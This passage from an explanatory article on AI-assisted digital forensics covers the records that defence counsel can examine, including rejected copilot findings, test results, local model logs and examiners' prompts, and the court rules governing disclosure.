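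| Rejected and withdrawn findings | Recover innocent explanations and see how often the copilot was wrong | Find a discarded draft that blamed the syncing program |
| Inventory of the evidence, with unread sources marked | Search where nobody looked | Ask an expert to decode the syncing log |
| Test results, including failures | Challenge the claimed error rate | Ask whether any test case included a syncing program |
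| Examiner's notes and edits | Check what she verified herself | Compare her wording with the copilot's |

Rejected findings are easy to overlook because they never reach the report. If an examiner rejected 20 of a copilot's 80 draft findings, the defence can ask how carefully she checked the other 60. Some rejections are only for duplication or poor wording, so the laboratory should record the reason for each.

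A laboratory that runs its own model may hold more records than it realises. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined three popular programs for running language models locally and recovered readable prompt histories and detailed usage logs. The examiner should preserve these files along with the official log. If a routine clean-up deletes them after the defence has asked for the prompts, the laboratory will have to explain why.

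National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that the makers of many of the most capable tools are reluctant to reveal their methods. Yet a hearing under a rule like 707 would probably require error rates, validation studies and details of the training data. Under Furman's draft note, judges would also ask whether the opponent and independent evaluators can get access to the system, for example through a research licence. A court can protect sensitive material by limiting who sees it, but it can't order a laboratory to produce a log that the vendor never kept.

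The rules on prompts are unsettled too. Baker Botts reports that only a handful of courts have decided which of an expert's prompts and AI work products can enter the record. An examiner should assume that an opposing lawyer may read her prompt aloud in court. "Find out whether anyone copied client files" will be easier to defend than "Find proof that Marsh stole the client list", even if both lead to the same six tool calls.
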